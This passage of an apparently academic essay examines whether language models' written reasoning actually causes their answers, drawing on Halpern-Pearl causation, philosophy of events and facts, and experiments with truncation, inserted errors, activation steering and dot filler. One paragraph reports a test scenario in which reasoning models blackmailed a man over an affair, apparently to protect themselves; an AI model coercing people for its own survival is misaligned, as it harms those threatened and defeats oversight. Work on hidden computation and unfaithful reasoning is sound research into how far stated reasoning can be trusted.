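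Second, the rule covers only omissions. If Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't carry a 1, its claim that it did was false, even if knowing this would not have changed what anyone predicted or permitted.

The third restriction comes from the nudges. No single nudge by the government's adviser would change what a reader predicts or permits, since each recommendation is defensible and might have been the same anyway. Applying the rule to one text at a time would therefore excuse every failure to mention a nudge. The rule has to apply to the model's conduct over many decisions, so the people best placed to apply it are those who can compare many of its answers and vary the suspected cause. A reader with a single transcript usually can't tell whether it leaves out something that matters.

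## When the answer would have been the same without the reasoning

A written step can contribute to a model's answer even if deleting or changing the step leaves the answer the same, because the model may have a second way of reaching that answer. Researchers often conclude from an unchanged answer that the step played no part, but this test can't detect the step's contribution when the model has such a backup.

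### Two routes to 30

Suppose again that the model remembers from training that a 5-12-13 triangle has a perimeter of 30 cm. S still stands for the written step "the hypotenuse is 13", but let U now stand for this memory, and take for granted the silent addition that S needs. Either S or U is enough for the answer A:

$$A = S \vee U$$

If the step and the memory are both active, the answer is overdetermined. Removing either one leaves the other, which still gives 30, so neither is a but-for cause.

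In preemption, one of the two does the work while the other stands by. Suppose the model uses its memory only when the text doesn't already contain what it needs, and let R be 1 if it does so. Then

$$R = U \wedge \neg S, \qquad A = S \vee R$$

In the actual run, S and U are 1 and R is 0, so the model took the 13 from its text and did not use its memory. If an experimenter deletes the step, R becomes 1 and the model still answers 30. Under the but-for test, the step is again not a cause, even though this time it was the only route the model used.

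Substituting the first of these equations into the second gives A = S OR U again. An experimenter who can only delete the step, block the memory or do both will therefore get the same answers under overdetermination and preemption. The same answers also fit a third case, the only one in which the written step doesn't contribute to the answer, because the memory determines the answer and the model would have used the step only if the memory had failed.

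### A definition that allows for backups

Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing on a house. Fire A gets there first and burns the house down, and many juries would call it the cause of the damage, even though fire B would otherwise have destroyed the house. Their definition of an actual cause keeps the but-for test but lets the tester change other things first. In the version they start from, which they later refine only slightly, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

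1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. The variables divide into a group Z, which contains X and whatever carries its influence to the outcome, and a group W, which contains the rest. For some choice of values, (a) changing X and giving W those values prevents the outcome. But (b) if X keeps its actual value, the outcome still happens when any of the variables in W take the chosen values, even if the tester holds any of the variables in Z at their actual values.
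3. X contains nothing superfluous, so "lighting a match and sneezing" doesn't count as the cause of a fire.

Part (a) lets the tester disable a backup cause. Part (b) prevents her from disabling the actual cause and thereby making a factor that had no effect look like a cause.

In the overdetermined triangle example, we can put U, the memory, in W and set it to 0. The model then answers 30 only if step S is kept, so S is a cause. By the same reasoning, U is a cause too. Halpern and Pearl reach the same conclusion about two arsonists who each drop a match, when either match alone would have burned down the whole forest.

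In the preemption case, the memory is idle, so R is actually 0. If R is held at 0, removing the step prevents the answer 30, so S is a cause. The memory doesn't meet the definition. It can make a difference only if the step is missing, so the tester has to set S to 0. Part (b) then requires the model to answer 30 even with R at its actual value of 0, but the model doesn't answer 30 when it uses neither the step nor the memory.

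*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the backup is a rule. A bank checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else without checking. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused a loan. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her. If her credit had been better, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. The but-for test therefore finds that neither her gender nor her credit was a cause. But if we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man. Her gender was the cause, and the credit check was an unused backup, like the memory.

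Halpern's modified definition of 2015 lets the tester hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) shows how this changes the results. In the overdetermined triangle, U is actually 1, and removing the step S while U is held there leaves the answer at 30. The answer changes only if S and U change together, so the cause is the pair, and the step is part of it. In the preemption case the result is the same as before, because the actual value of R is already 0.

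| Case | But-for test | Halpern and Pearl | Halpern's modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step and unwritten computation both needed | each is a cause | each is a cause | each is a cause |
| Overdetermination | neither | each is a cause | the two together |
| Preemption, memory idle | neither | the step only | the step only |

The last row depends on including R. Without it, the equation is A = S OR U, and the original definition counts the idle memory as a cause. So a researcher can't use the definition to find out which route the model used. She has to know that already, and she can't learn it from a deletion test.

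The definitions also give different results when causes are unequal in strength. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Bob dies after Jane gives him half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Jane is a cause under the original definition but not under the modified one, because Julie's dose was enough to kill Bob and he would have lived if she had given him none. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, Jane would be a cause under the modified definition too, since both women would have had to act differently for Bob to live. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why the status of Jane's action should depend on options that Julie didn't take.

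A written step is in Jane's position when it supplies half the support an answer needs and a memory supplies all of it. Under the modified definition, whether the step counts as part of the cause depends on whether the researcher lets the memory disappear completely or only weaken. Since that choice about the causal model doesn't change the run, it seems better to say that the step contributed.

### Beliefs held for two good reasons

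People's beliefs raise the same problem. Epistemologists distinguish having a reason for a belief from basing the belief on it, much as Davidson distinguished having a reason for an action from acting on it. Suppose Ana believes her train leaves at nine because she read it on the timetable and because a guard told her. Either would have convinced her, so she would still believe it without the other. If a belief is based only on reasons it couldn't have survived without, Ana's belief is based on neither, which can't be right. Most people would say she believes it for both reasons.

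Ana and Ben have read the same timetable, heard the same guard, and formed the same belief about their train. Ana trusts both sources, but Ben thinks timetables are always out of date and believes only the guard. Both would keep their belief without the timetable, but only Ana would keep hers without the guard. So one way to find out whether a reason supports a belief is to remove the other support and see whether the belief remains.

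That test isn't perfect either. Cara relies on the guard and gives the timetable no thought, but if the guard had said nothing, she would have trusted the timetable and held the same belief, as Ana would. Removing the other support therefore shows that a reason could have produced the belief, but not that it did.

If all three give "it's on the timetable" as their reason, Ana's account is true but partial, while Ben and Cara name a reason they didn't use. A model that writes out Pythagoras and can also recall the 30 may be like any of them. The sole-cause requirement would reject all three explanations, even though the timetable is one of Ana's reasons.

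### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the standard tests in 2023 in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, looking for post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is already guaranteed. In one test, they cut the model's reasoning short after each sentence, asked for an answer and counted how often it matched the original answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions.

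In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the tested model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. When the second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the tested model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

Lanham and colleagues scored the truncation and added-mistakes tests so that 0 means the answer never changed. AQuA scored 0.44 for truncation and 0.52 for added mistakes, while ARC Easy, the easiest science set, scored 0.02 and 0.07. But on ARC Easy the model was right 96% of the time with or without written reasoning. It could reach nearly every answer another way, so truncation could hardly have changed the answers even if the model had used its reasoning every time. On AQuA it was right 28% of the time without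 reasoning and 43% with it, so answering without reasoning often failed. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its reasoning when it does badly without it. Alternatively, the model may rely on its reasoning equally on both sets, with truncation changing the answer only when the model can't reach it another way.

On all eight tasks, added mistakes scored higher than truncation. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because the model wrote the rest of its reasoning afresh after each mistake. But some difference is also to be expected. Deleting the 13 from the triangle solution leaves nothing in the text to contradict the model's memory of 30, whereas replacing it with 16 makes the text imply 33. If the model then answers 33, it has followed the text over its memory.

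Even if the model answers 30, it may have used the original 13. Ana relies on both her sources when they agree. If someone changed the timetable to half past nine, she might go with the guard, but that wouldn't mean the timetable had never influenced her. Adding a mistake can therefore reveal some causes that truncation misses, but it can't reveal a step that the model uses only when the step agrees with the model's other information.

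Lanham and colleagues write that reasoning can be post-hoc and still be faithful, and that no single test is conclusive evidence that reasoning is faithful.

### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

A single yes or no doesn't distinguish a step that did nothing from a step that had a backup. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts two probabilities from Judea Pearl that can separate these cases. Let y be the correct answer, C the model's reasoning, and A_C the answer the model gives with reasoning C. Let C′ be the same reasoning after someone replaces one step with a wrong version and the model rewrites the later steps to follow from it.

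- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that C would have produced y in a case where the model, with other reasoning or none, got the answer wrong.
- The probability of necessity is the chance that C′ would have produced something other than y in a case where the model, with C, got it right.
- The combined score is the probability that both would happen:

$$\text{PNS} = P(A_{C} = y,\; A_{C'} \neq y)$$

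In the overdetermined triangle example, the written step is fully sufficient, since it would lead a model that hadn't memorized the perimeter to answer 30. Its necessity is 0 because the model would still answer 30 from memory without it. A decorative step would score 0 on both sufficiency and necessity. The combined score is 0 for both steps, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

The combined score is better suited to shortening reasoning, which is how Yu and colleagues use it. They generate several replacements for a step and have a validation model rate each resulting chain. The step's score is 1 minus the average rating, so a step scores 0.3 if seven out of ten replacement chains pass. They delete steps that score below a threshold. With Qwen-2.5-72B on GSM8K word problems, one version of the method cut the average solution from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%.

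This shows that a model can do without most of the steps, but they may still have affected its answer when they were present. The scores also count only correct answers, so they don't measure whether reasoning that led to a mistake was faithful. The validation model rates the logic of the replacement chains as well as their answers, so a step may score highly just because its replacements were poor arguments.

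### Does a backup limit the effect to 1/k?

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time and showing the model the question with the remaining sentences. They called a step necessary if the answer changed. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, only 0.1% of steps were necessary, and Basu and Chakraborty describe such reasoning as decorative.

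They see that redundant pathways could also explain the result, and try to rule this out with arithmetic. Suppose a model has k independent pathways, each sufficient to reach the answer. They argue that removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of the pathways, so the measured necessity should be at most 1/k. For GPT-5.4, they conclude that k would have to be at least 1,000, which is absurd for a choice between "positive" and "negative".

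The calculation gives no reason to reject the redundancy explanation. If each pathway suffices alone, disrupting one leaves the others to give the same answer, so the measured necessity should be 0 whenever there are two or more pathways. A figure of 0.1% is about what two pathways would produce. The calculation also reverses the inequality. If necessity is at most 1/k, where k is the number of pathways, then k is at most 1 divided by the necessity, so 0.1% would mean at most 1,000 pathways.

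A limit of 1/k would hold if the model picked one of its pathways at random each time and had no fallback if it failed. 1/k is also the value of a different quantity, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which Urbaniak and colleagues describe. It equals 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. With k sufficient pathways, the other k − 1 all have to be switched off before the outcome depends on the remaining one, so each has a responsibility of 1/k. In the overdetermined triangle, the written step has a responsibility of one half, but deleting it has no effect.

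A step can also be unnecessary because another step repeats its information. If "the hypotenuse is 13" is deleted from the triangle solution, the next line, 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, still contains both the 13 and the answer. This kind of overlap may help explain why DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on GSM8K was 55 percentage points higher when it wrote out its reasoning, even though only 3.6% of its individual steps were necessary.

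Basu and Chakraborty's high scores need as much caution as their low ones. They report that 88.3% of o4-mini's reasoning steps on film reviews were necessary, and take this as a sign of genuine reasoning. But when they gave o4-mini a review with just one of those steps, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match the verdict about half the time. The scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in most of those replies, and the same fault may have inflated the 88.3%.

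### Writing the rest again

A model that writes its reasoning afresh after a deletion may simply state the missing idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) built a method around this problem. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, let the model write everything after that point again 100 times, and compare the final decisions. In the simplest version, a sentence's importance is

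$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{decision} \mid \text{a different sentence here})\;\|\;p(\text{decision} \mid \text{the original sentence})\,\big]$$

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical, and about 0.003 if one of two equally likely outcomes becomes 54% likely. A stricter version uses only the runs in which the idea never comes back. Macar and colleagues also count how many times they have to intervene before it stays away, and call this the sentence's resilience.

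In a test scenario, four reasoning models threatened to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences that seem to state this motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four interventions, and their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail mattered more. The simpler measure had missed this difference because it gave every kind of sentence a roughly similar score.

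For stated reasoning, this method improves on deleting a sentence once because it also removes other written statements of the same reason. But a concern for survival could still affect the network's computation in runs where the model never writes it down. Macar and colleagues say that the survival sentences seem to be more after-the-fact rationalisations than causes. Their results support the narrower claim that the models didn't need those sentences to choose blackmail.

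They also found that artificial edits can understate the effect of reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, sentences the researchers wrote to discourage the plan had no effect on the surrounding text in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for discouraging sentences the model generated itself. The researchers' sentences barely changed the blackmail rate, while some of the model's own cut it by as much as 100%. A null result can therefore occur simply because the inserted sentence looked out of place.

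### Answers formed before the reasoning

The backups discussed so far are mostly hypothetical, but researchers can look for them inside a network. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) examined five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four tasks with two possible answers. They used each model's internal activity at the last token before the reasoning began to predict its final answer. They scored these predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was always above 0.98 for questions about historical anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour, but ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning also raised the models' accuracy most on logical deduction, so they seem to have worked out much of the answer to those questions as they wrote.

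An early signal could predict the answer without affecting it. To test for an effect, Cox and colleagues pushed the model's activity towards the opposite answer throughout the reasoning, which flipped the answer in more than half of the cases. That rate alone is weak evidence, because a model damaged enough to guess would flip about half of its answers on a two-way choice, and strong pushes in random directions did level off near half. The better evidence is that pushes in the predicted direction always flipped more answers than random ones.

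When the push flipped the model's answer, the reasoning usually went wrong in one of two ways. Sometimes the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which suggests that the push didn't change the answer through the argument. At other times the model made up false premises that supported the new answer. In those cases the reasoning may have helped produce the answer, because the push acted on every reasoning token and could have changed the premises, which then changed the answer.

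An early leaning towards an answer also doesn't guarantee that the model will give it. On questions about sport, the signal predicted Gemma 2 9B's final answer with an AUC of 0.956, but the model was right 89.0% of the time with reasoning and 77.8% without it. The two accuracies come from different prompts, but they suggest that the reasoning changed at least some of the answers. Cox and colleagues have good evidence that a model can often reach its answer in a way it doesn't write down, but this doesn't show whether the model also used the reasoning it did write.

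### Tests that switch on the backup

In the preemption equations, deleting the step makes the model use its memory. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found signs of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, when it added three-digit numbers. The model breaks a sum such as 111 + 435 into written steps: 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. When they changed 511 to 611 in the second step, the model should have written 641 if it was adding the numbers on the page. On average across the steps they tested, the model's next output followed the changed number only 39.3% of the time.

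At the last step, the model only has to copy the total. When that total was changed, the model copied the changed one about half the time and gave the original otherwise. Kang and colleagues infer that in at least half the cases the model had already determined the answer independently of its reasoning. But the correct 541 + 5 was still in the text, so the model might have got the total from that.

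When the researchers let the model continue writing after an inserted error, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 cases they read. In another 23.3%, it reached the right answer by adding an unnecessary step that made the error harmless or by ignoring its own steps. Because the model often detects the tampering, the researchers suspect that tampering itself changes how the model gets its answer.

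To check, they left the text alone and changed the network's internal record of the number at different layers. In the second step, changes at layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered sum, while changes at earlier or later layers mostly left the original sum. They suggest that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies, and that a change affects the sum if it comes after this check but before the answer is set. They also report that making the model process edited text with attention patterns from undisturbed runs can likewise shift it onto a different causal pathway.

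These experiments come close to the test that Halpern and Pearl's definition requires. Freezing the attention pattern is meant to keep the backup idle while the step is changed. If the answer then follows the changed step, the model was probably using the step all along, and the ordinary text edit missed this because it switched on another route. But a network that processes an error with the attention pattern of an undisturbed run is in a state it would never reach on its own, so the experiment may create a dependence that wasn't there before. Kang and colleagues conclude that it may be very hard to verify how a model works when nobody is interfering with it.

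### Nonsense words and harder problems

Another approach is to choose problems for which a model is unlikely to have another way to reach the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, September 2026) used chains of facts about invented words, which no model could have memorised. To answer a question, the model had to look up two to six facts in the prompt, one after the other, and write down each result. The researchers worked out in advance which answer should follow if one written result were changed, then replaced the model's internal record of that result with its record of a different one.

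Qwen3-4B's answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases. Putting the same record in a random place did this 11.3% of the time, and changing the underlying fact in the prompt did it 83% of the time. Because the predicted answer was a specific wrong one, general damage to the network could hardly explain the result. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% for two lookups to 29.7% for six.

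Editing the text instead changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models depend on their reasoning, and that its scores are upper bounds. A visible edit may give a step more influence than it normally has, but their own method probably misses some dependence. It alters the record at only one layer, so the layers below still hold the original word. Even the change to the underlying fact, which should have worked every time, failed in 17% of cases. The true rate could lie between the two figures. Text editing also doesn't give an upper bound in general, since it seems to have understated the dependence with GPT-OSS-20B.

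*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also from September 2026, varies how hard the problems are. Its authors corrupted one step in a correct solution, cut off everything after it, and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B-IT carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 40.9% on the hard reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Its normal accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it carried through more errors where it was less accurate. The kind of error mattered much less. For example, wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K.

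The paper concludes that the model ignores its reasoning on easy tasks. But, as in Han and colleagues' test with planted flawed reasoning, a model that is good at spotting errors can recover from them even if it normally uses every step, and it is likely to spot them best on easy tasks. The paper tries to separate silent recoveries from open corrections, but the results depend heavily on the instructions given to the language model that classified them. The share classified as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four sets of instructions, and human readers' classifications were closest to the high figure. Even a silent recovery doesn't show that the model ignored the flawed step, since it may have read and rejected the step without mentioning it.

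Results on GSM8K also depend heavily on the intervention. Bao and colleagues found that corrupting the numbers throughout the reasoning severely reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy. Gemma, however, almost always recovered from one false step when it could continue writing. Besides using different models, the two experiments tested different abilities, the first to do without most of the reasoning and the second to repair a single line.

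### What a null result licenses

Basu and Chakraborty begin with a patient who develops mottled skin and kidney damage two weeks after a heart procedure. Claude Opus 4.6 lists these findings, adds a raised count of one type of white blood cell, and diagnoses cholesterol embolization syndrome. They ask whether the model would give the same answer without the step about the blood cells. Across 486 medical questions, removing any one step of its reasoning changed its answer less than 2% of the time.

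The result shows that Claude Opus could do without any one sentence of its reasoning as long as it had the question and the other sentences. It doesn't show that the sentences had no effect when they were present. A doctor with several findings that all point to the same diagnosis would keep that diagnosis after losing any one of them, but this wouldn't mean she had ignored them all.

When an answer stays the same after an intervention on a reasoning step, the researcher has learned that the answer didn't depend on that step under that intervention. To conclude that the step played no part, she also needs to know something about the backup cause that could have produced the answer without it. Dyrkolbotn proposes a "principle of presumption", under which we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. An unchanged answer isn't independent evidence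 of preemption, because overdetermination would also leave the answer unchanged.

A better test of the triangle solution would compare four conditions, keeping or deleting the hypotenuse step both when the model can recall the answer and when it can't. Recall is hard to block directly, but a researcher could ask about legs of 5.3 and 11.7 cm, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. If deleting the hypotenuse changes the answer for that triangle, the model can use such steps when it can't recall the answer. But like Cara, it may not have used the step for the 5-12-13 triangle.

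Settling that would require evidence about the original run, such as whether the network used the written 13 to produce the 30. The formal definition can't supply this evidence. Urbaniak and colleagues point out that applying such a definition exactly is feasible only for toy examples, because the number of possible sets of variables to search grows exponentially. They sample the sets at random instead, which makes larger models manageable but can miss a rare set that would have revealed the dependence. Their method also requires a causal model of the system, and nobody has a complete one for a large language model.

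For now, we can't tell from an unchanged answer whether the written step is an accurate, incomplete or misleading account of how the model got 30.

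## Objects, events and facts: what about a reasoning step does the causing

Even if an experiment shows that a network used the written step "the hypotenuse is 13" when it answered 30, the claim that the step caused the answer is ambiguous. "The step" may refer to a piece of text, which is an object, or to an event, such as the model's writing or processing that text. The claim may also be about the fact that the step gives 13 as the length of the hypotenuse. These distinctions matter because a text can help cause an answer even if its meaning plays no part, and people who read stated reasoning rely on its meaning. Philosophers developed the distinctions for bombs, hotplates and minds, so applying them to stated reasoning extends their views.

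### Can a text be a cause?

Baron-Schmitt's *Thing Causation* opens with a passage in which Hume treats one object as the cause of another and adds that an action or motion is "nothing but the object itself, consider'd in a certain light". Most analytic philosophers now disagree. When a bomb explodes and a building collapses, people can blame the bomb or the explosion. On the orthodox view, the explosion is the real cause, and the bomb counts as a cause only because it took part in the explosion.

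The orthodox view seems right about texts. A transcript can sit in a file for a year and produce no answer until a model processes it. C. D. Broad raised a similar objection to treating any object as a cause. An object exists both before and after its supposed effect, so it can't by itself explain why the effect happened when it did.

Baron-Schmitt nevertheless defends objects as causes. On his view, one thing causes another to do something, usually by doing something itself, as the bomb causes the building to collapse by exploding. Exploding happens at a particular time, which suggests a reply to Broad. E. J. Lowe had proposed that we can translate such claims into claims about events and back. Baron-Schmitt's counterexample is a man who waves at his neighbour with both hands. A fence hides his left hand, and she waves back because she sees the right one. The claim that he caused her to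 wave back by waving is true and doesn't specify which wave was the cause, but Lowe's translation wrongly counts the left-handed wave as a cause.

The triangle solution has the same problem, because it contains 13 twice, in "the hypotenuse is 13" and in "5 + 12 + 13 = 30". If someone says the model got to 30 by writing 13, we don't know which 13 it used.

A text also does very little. Baron-Schmitt uses a grammatical test to separate what things do from how they are: "one thing the rocks did was cascade" makes sense, but "one thing she did was be tall" doesn't. Meaning something also fails the test, so it belongs to how a text is. But he allows in a note that a thing can cause something by being a certain way. A step might then cause the answer by meaning that the hypotenuse is 13, or merely by being a certain string of tokens. So even if texts are causes, we still have to find out which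 of their properties matter to the answer.

Agent causation doesn't help either, because a text isn't an agent. Thomas Reid and Roderick Chisholm held that agents cause things in a special way, while in the rest of nature events cause events. Someone could argue that the model is the agent and the text is its tool, but we would still need to know what about the text affects the answer.

### Writing a step and using it

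In this passage, Hume also distinguishes causing an object to exist from causing it to move or act. Writing a reasoning step and using it are likewise different events with different causes. The model writes the "13" by picking it as the next token, and the 13 can be a cause of the 30 only if the model then uses it to compute the answer.

The text of a reasoning step can affect the answer even if the model didn't write it. If an experimenter types the 13 into the text, the model may process it the same way as if it had written it. Editing experiments therefore test the effects of the text, but don't reveal why the model would have written it. Hint tests examine what leads the model to write the text. A professor's suggestion, for example, may cause a model to write a misleading argument, but this doesn't establish whether the argument then influences the answer.

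The triangle is also different from the text about it. The hypotenuse is 13 cm long, which helps explain why a competent model writes 13. But if an experimenter replaces the written 13 with 16 and the model answers 33, the triangle hasn't changed. Any effect the step has on the answer therefore depends on the text, whether or not the text is true.

### One event or several

Philosophers who agree that causes are events disagree about how finely to divide them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the metaphysics of causation uses Davidson's example of a metal ball that spins on a hotplate and heats up at the same time. Quine identified an event with a region of space and time, which makes the rotation and the heating one event. But the heating warms the surroundings, and the rotation doesn't seem to. In 1969 Davidson proposed that events are the same if they have the same causes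 and effects. This rule doesn't settle whether the rotation and the heating are one event, because anyone who thinks they are will say the rotation warms the surroundings too.

Kim distinguishes events more finely. For him, an event consists of an object, a property and the time at which the object has the property. Rotating and heating up are different properties, so they belong to different events.

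When the model processes the hypotenuse step, it processes a string of tokens that is also a statement about a hypotenuse. Davidson would normally treat processing the tokens and processing the statement as one event under two descriptions, with the same effects however anyone describes it. So if processing the tokens caused the answer of 30, processing the statement did too, even if the network would have responded in the same way had those tokens been about football. On Kim's account, the step's consisting of those tokens and its having that meaning can be separate events, and perhaps only one of them affected the answer. Davidson's coarser events therefore make it too easy for a step to count as a cause, at least if the question is whether the model used the step's meaning.

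Another way to be precise is to take causes to be facts, as Jonathan Bennett and D. H. Mellor do. One reason to do this is that absences seem to have effects. If Anna fails to water her plant and it dies, there may be no event of not watering, but it is a fact that she didn't water it. Facts also allow distinctions that a coarse account of events doesn't. For example, the fact that the step contains the token "13" is different from the fact that it gives the length of the hypotenuse.

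Fred Dretske argued for fine distinctions between causes with an example about emphasis. Susan steals a bike from a shop whose security is so good that anyone who steals anything is arrested. Her *stealing* the bike caused her arrest, but it sounds false to say that her stealing the *bike* caused it, since she would also have been arrested for stealing a canoe.

We can treat the written 13 in the same way. If a model gives the same answer when the step contains "thirteen", then writing the number in *digits* made no difference. If it answers 33 when the step contains "16", then writing *13* did make a difference. Some philosophers explain such pairs of sentences without making causes more finely grained. The Encyclopedia entry describes Strevens's view that these sentences are really about explanation, and Schaffer's view that causation itself involves contrasts, such as 13 rather than 16.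 An experimenter would compare 13 with "thirteen" and with 16 on any of these theories, so she need not choose between them.

### The soprano and the glass

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske imagines a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness of the sound, not because of what the words mean. It would have broken even if they had meant something else, or nothing.

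Dretske wanted to know whether thoughts are like this. *It Is What You Think* quotes his 1990 description of the prevailing view among materialists, that the meaning of a physical event doesn't help explain the event's effects. Loewer's *Mental causation* (1998) lists three features that make mental properties seem irrelevant: different substances can realise them, many depend on a person's relations to things outside the body, and many seem subjective. The first two also apply to the meaning of a reasoning step. A person can write 13 in digits, words or Braille, and the digits mean thirteen because of how people use them. Loewer adds that philosophers don't agree about what makes any property causally relevant.

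Davidson's view of causes as coarse events leaves open the question of whether a reasoning step's meaning mattered. *Functional Explanations* (2014) endorses Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer's 1987 point that describing the same events at different levels is compatible with giving mental properties causal relevance of a sort. With a language model, researchers can investigate the question by rewording a step while keeping its meaning, or by removing the meaning while keeping some text.

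### Rewording the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues reworded a model's reasoning to test whether the model was storing useful information in punctuation or word choice, where a person wouldn't notice it. A second model reworded the opening sentences, and the original model then wrote the rest and answered. The second model never saw the question, so nothing prompted it to steer the text towards a particular answer. The researchers didn't reword the end of the reasoning because the last sentences almost always give the answer, which any rewording would preserve. Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all of the eight tasks.

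This result comes mostly from one task. Rewording can remove a benefit only if the reasoning provided one. Reasoning raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on the algebra problems in AQuA but by less than 5 on every other task, and it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks a model to complete a text. Rewording would also preserve a code that depended on which points the model made or the order it made them in.

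A model that ignored its reasoning would also pass this test, so the result is more informative alongside the test in which Lanham and colleagues added mistakes to the reasoning. Those mistakes changed the meaning and often changed the answers on AQuA. Together, the two results suggest that on those problems the model's answer depended more on the reasoning's meaning than on its wording.

### Dots instead of words

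Lanham and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps only because it gives the model more computation before it answers. They replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest of the 100 passages the model had written for the question. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any task, and on two tasks accuracy fell slightly as the strings got longer.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that this wasn't a limit of the architecture. They trained a small Llama model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of short number strings, such as 01 and 73, and must decide whether any three of them add up to a number ending in zero in every position. With lists of 12, a model that processed a row of dots before answering reached 100% accuracy. Models that answered immediately reached 66%, which Pfau and colleagues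 describe as near random, although they had trained for five times as many steps. On a related puzzle about pairs, accuracy was 78.7% without dots, 93.6% with them and 95.1% with written reasoning.

The network can use each dot to add one pair of strings from the list, and in the next layer it can look for a third string that brings the total to zero. To check whether the network was using the dots, Pfau and colleagues retrained only its final attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

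Here the dots contribute to the answer even though they have no meaning. They resemble the soprano's singing, except that her words meant something.

Training on dots alone left the model's accuracy at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. The model learned to use dots only when its training also included written solutions that broke the puzzle into sums it could do in parallel. When later steps in the solutions depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, the model failed to learn to use dots in eight of nine runs.

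Some much larger models now benefit from dots without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which have 671 billion and about a trillion parameters. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, putting dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi's from 18.4% to 36.4%. Counting or reciting the alphabet helped about as much as dots, while scrambled sequences helped less. Another very large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on a task about letters but not on addition.

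These results complicate a common test of faithfulness, which replaces a model's reasoning with dots and checks whether its answer changes. Wang and colleagues still score models by how many of 500 answers change under this test. If a model can compute over the dots, an unchanged answer may come from new hidden computation that the dots made possible. Zaman and Srivastava reduce this risk by using a single set of three dots, which they chose because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. Both versions remove the words and their meaning together, so a changed answer shows that something about the text mattered, but not that its meaning did.

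Dots also have a theoretical limit. A row of dots is the same for every question, so a model can't use it to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. Pfau and colleagues explain that long enough written reasoning lets a transformer solve some sequential problems, such as whether two points in a graph are connected, but that dots are not expected to do the same. For those problems, it must matter which tokens the model writes.

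Still, tokens can affect the answer through something other than their English meaning. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning tokens" from "reasoning text", which is the same tokens as a person reads them. The paper recommends interpreting the tokens as carriers of the computation's state from one pass to the next, rather than as English. The two readings can still agree. In the triangle solution, the state the model needs to carry forward may simply be that the hypotenuse is 13.

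### Reasoning about the wrong maze

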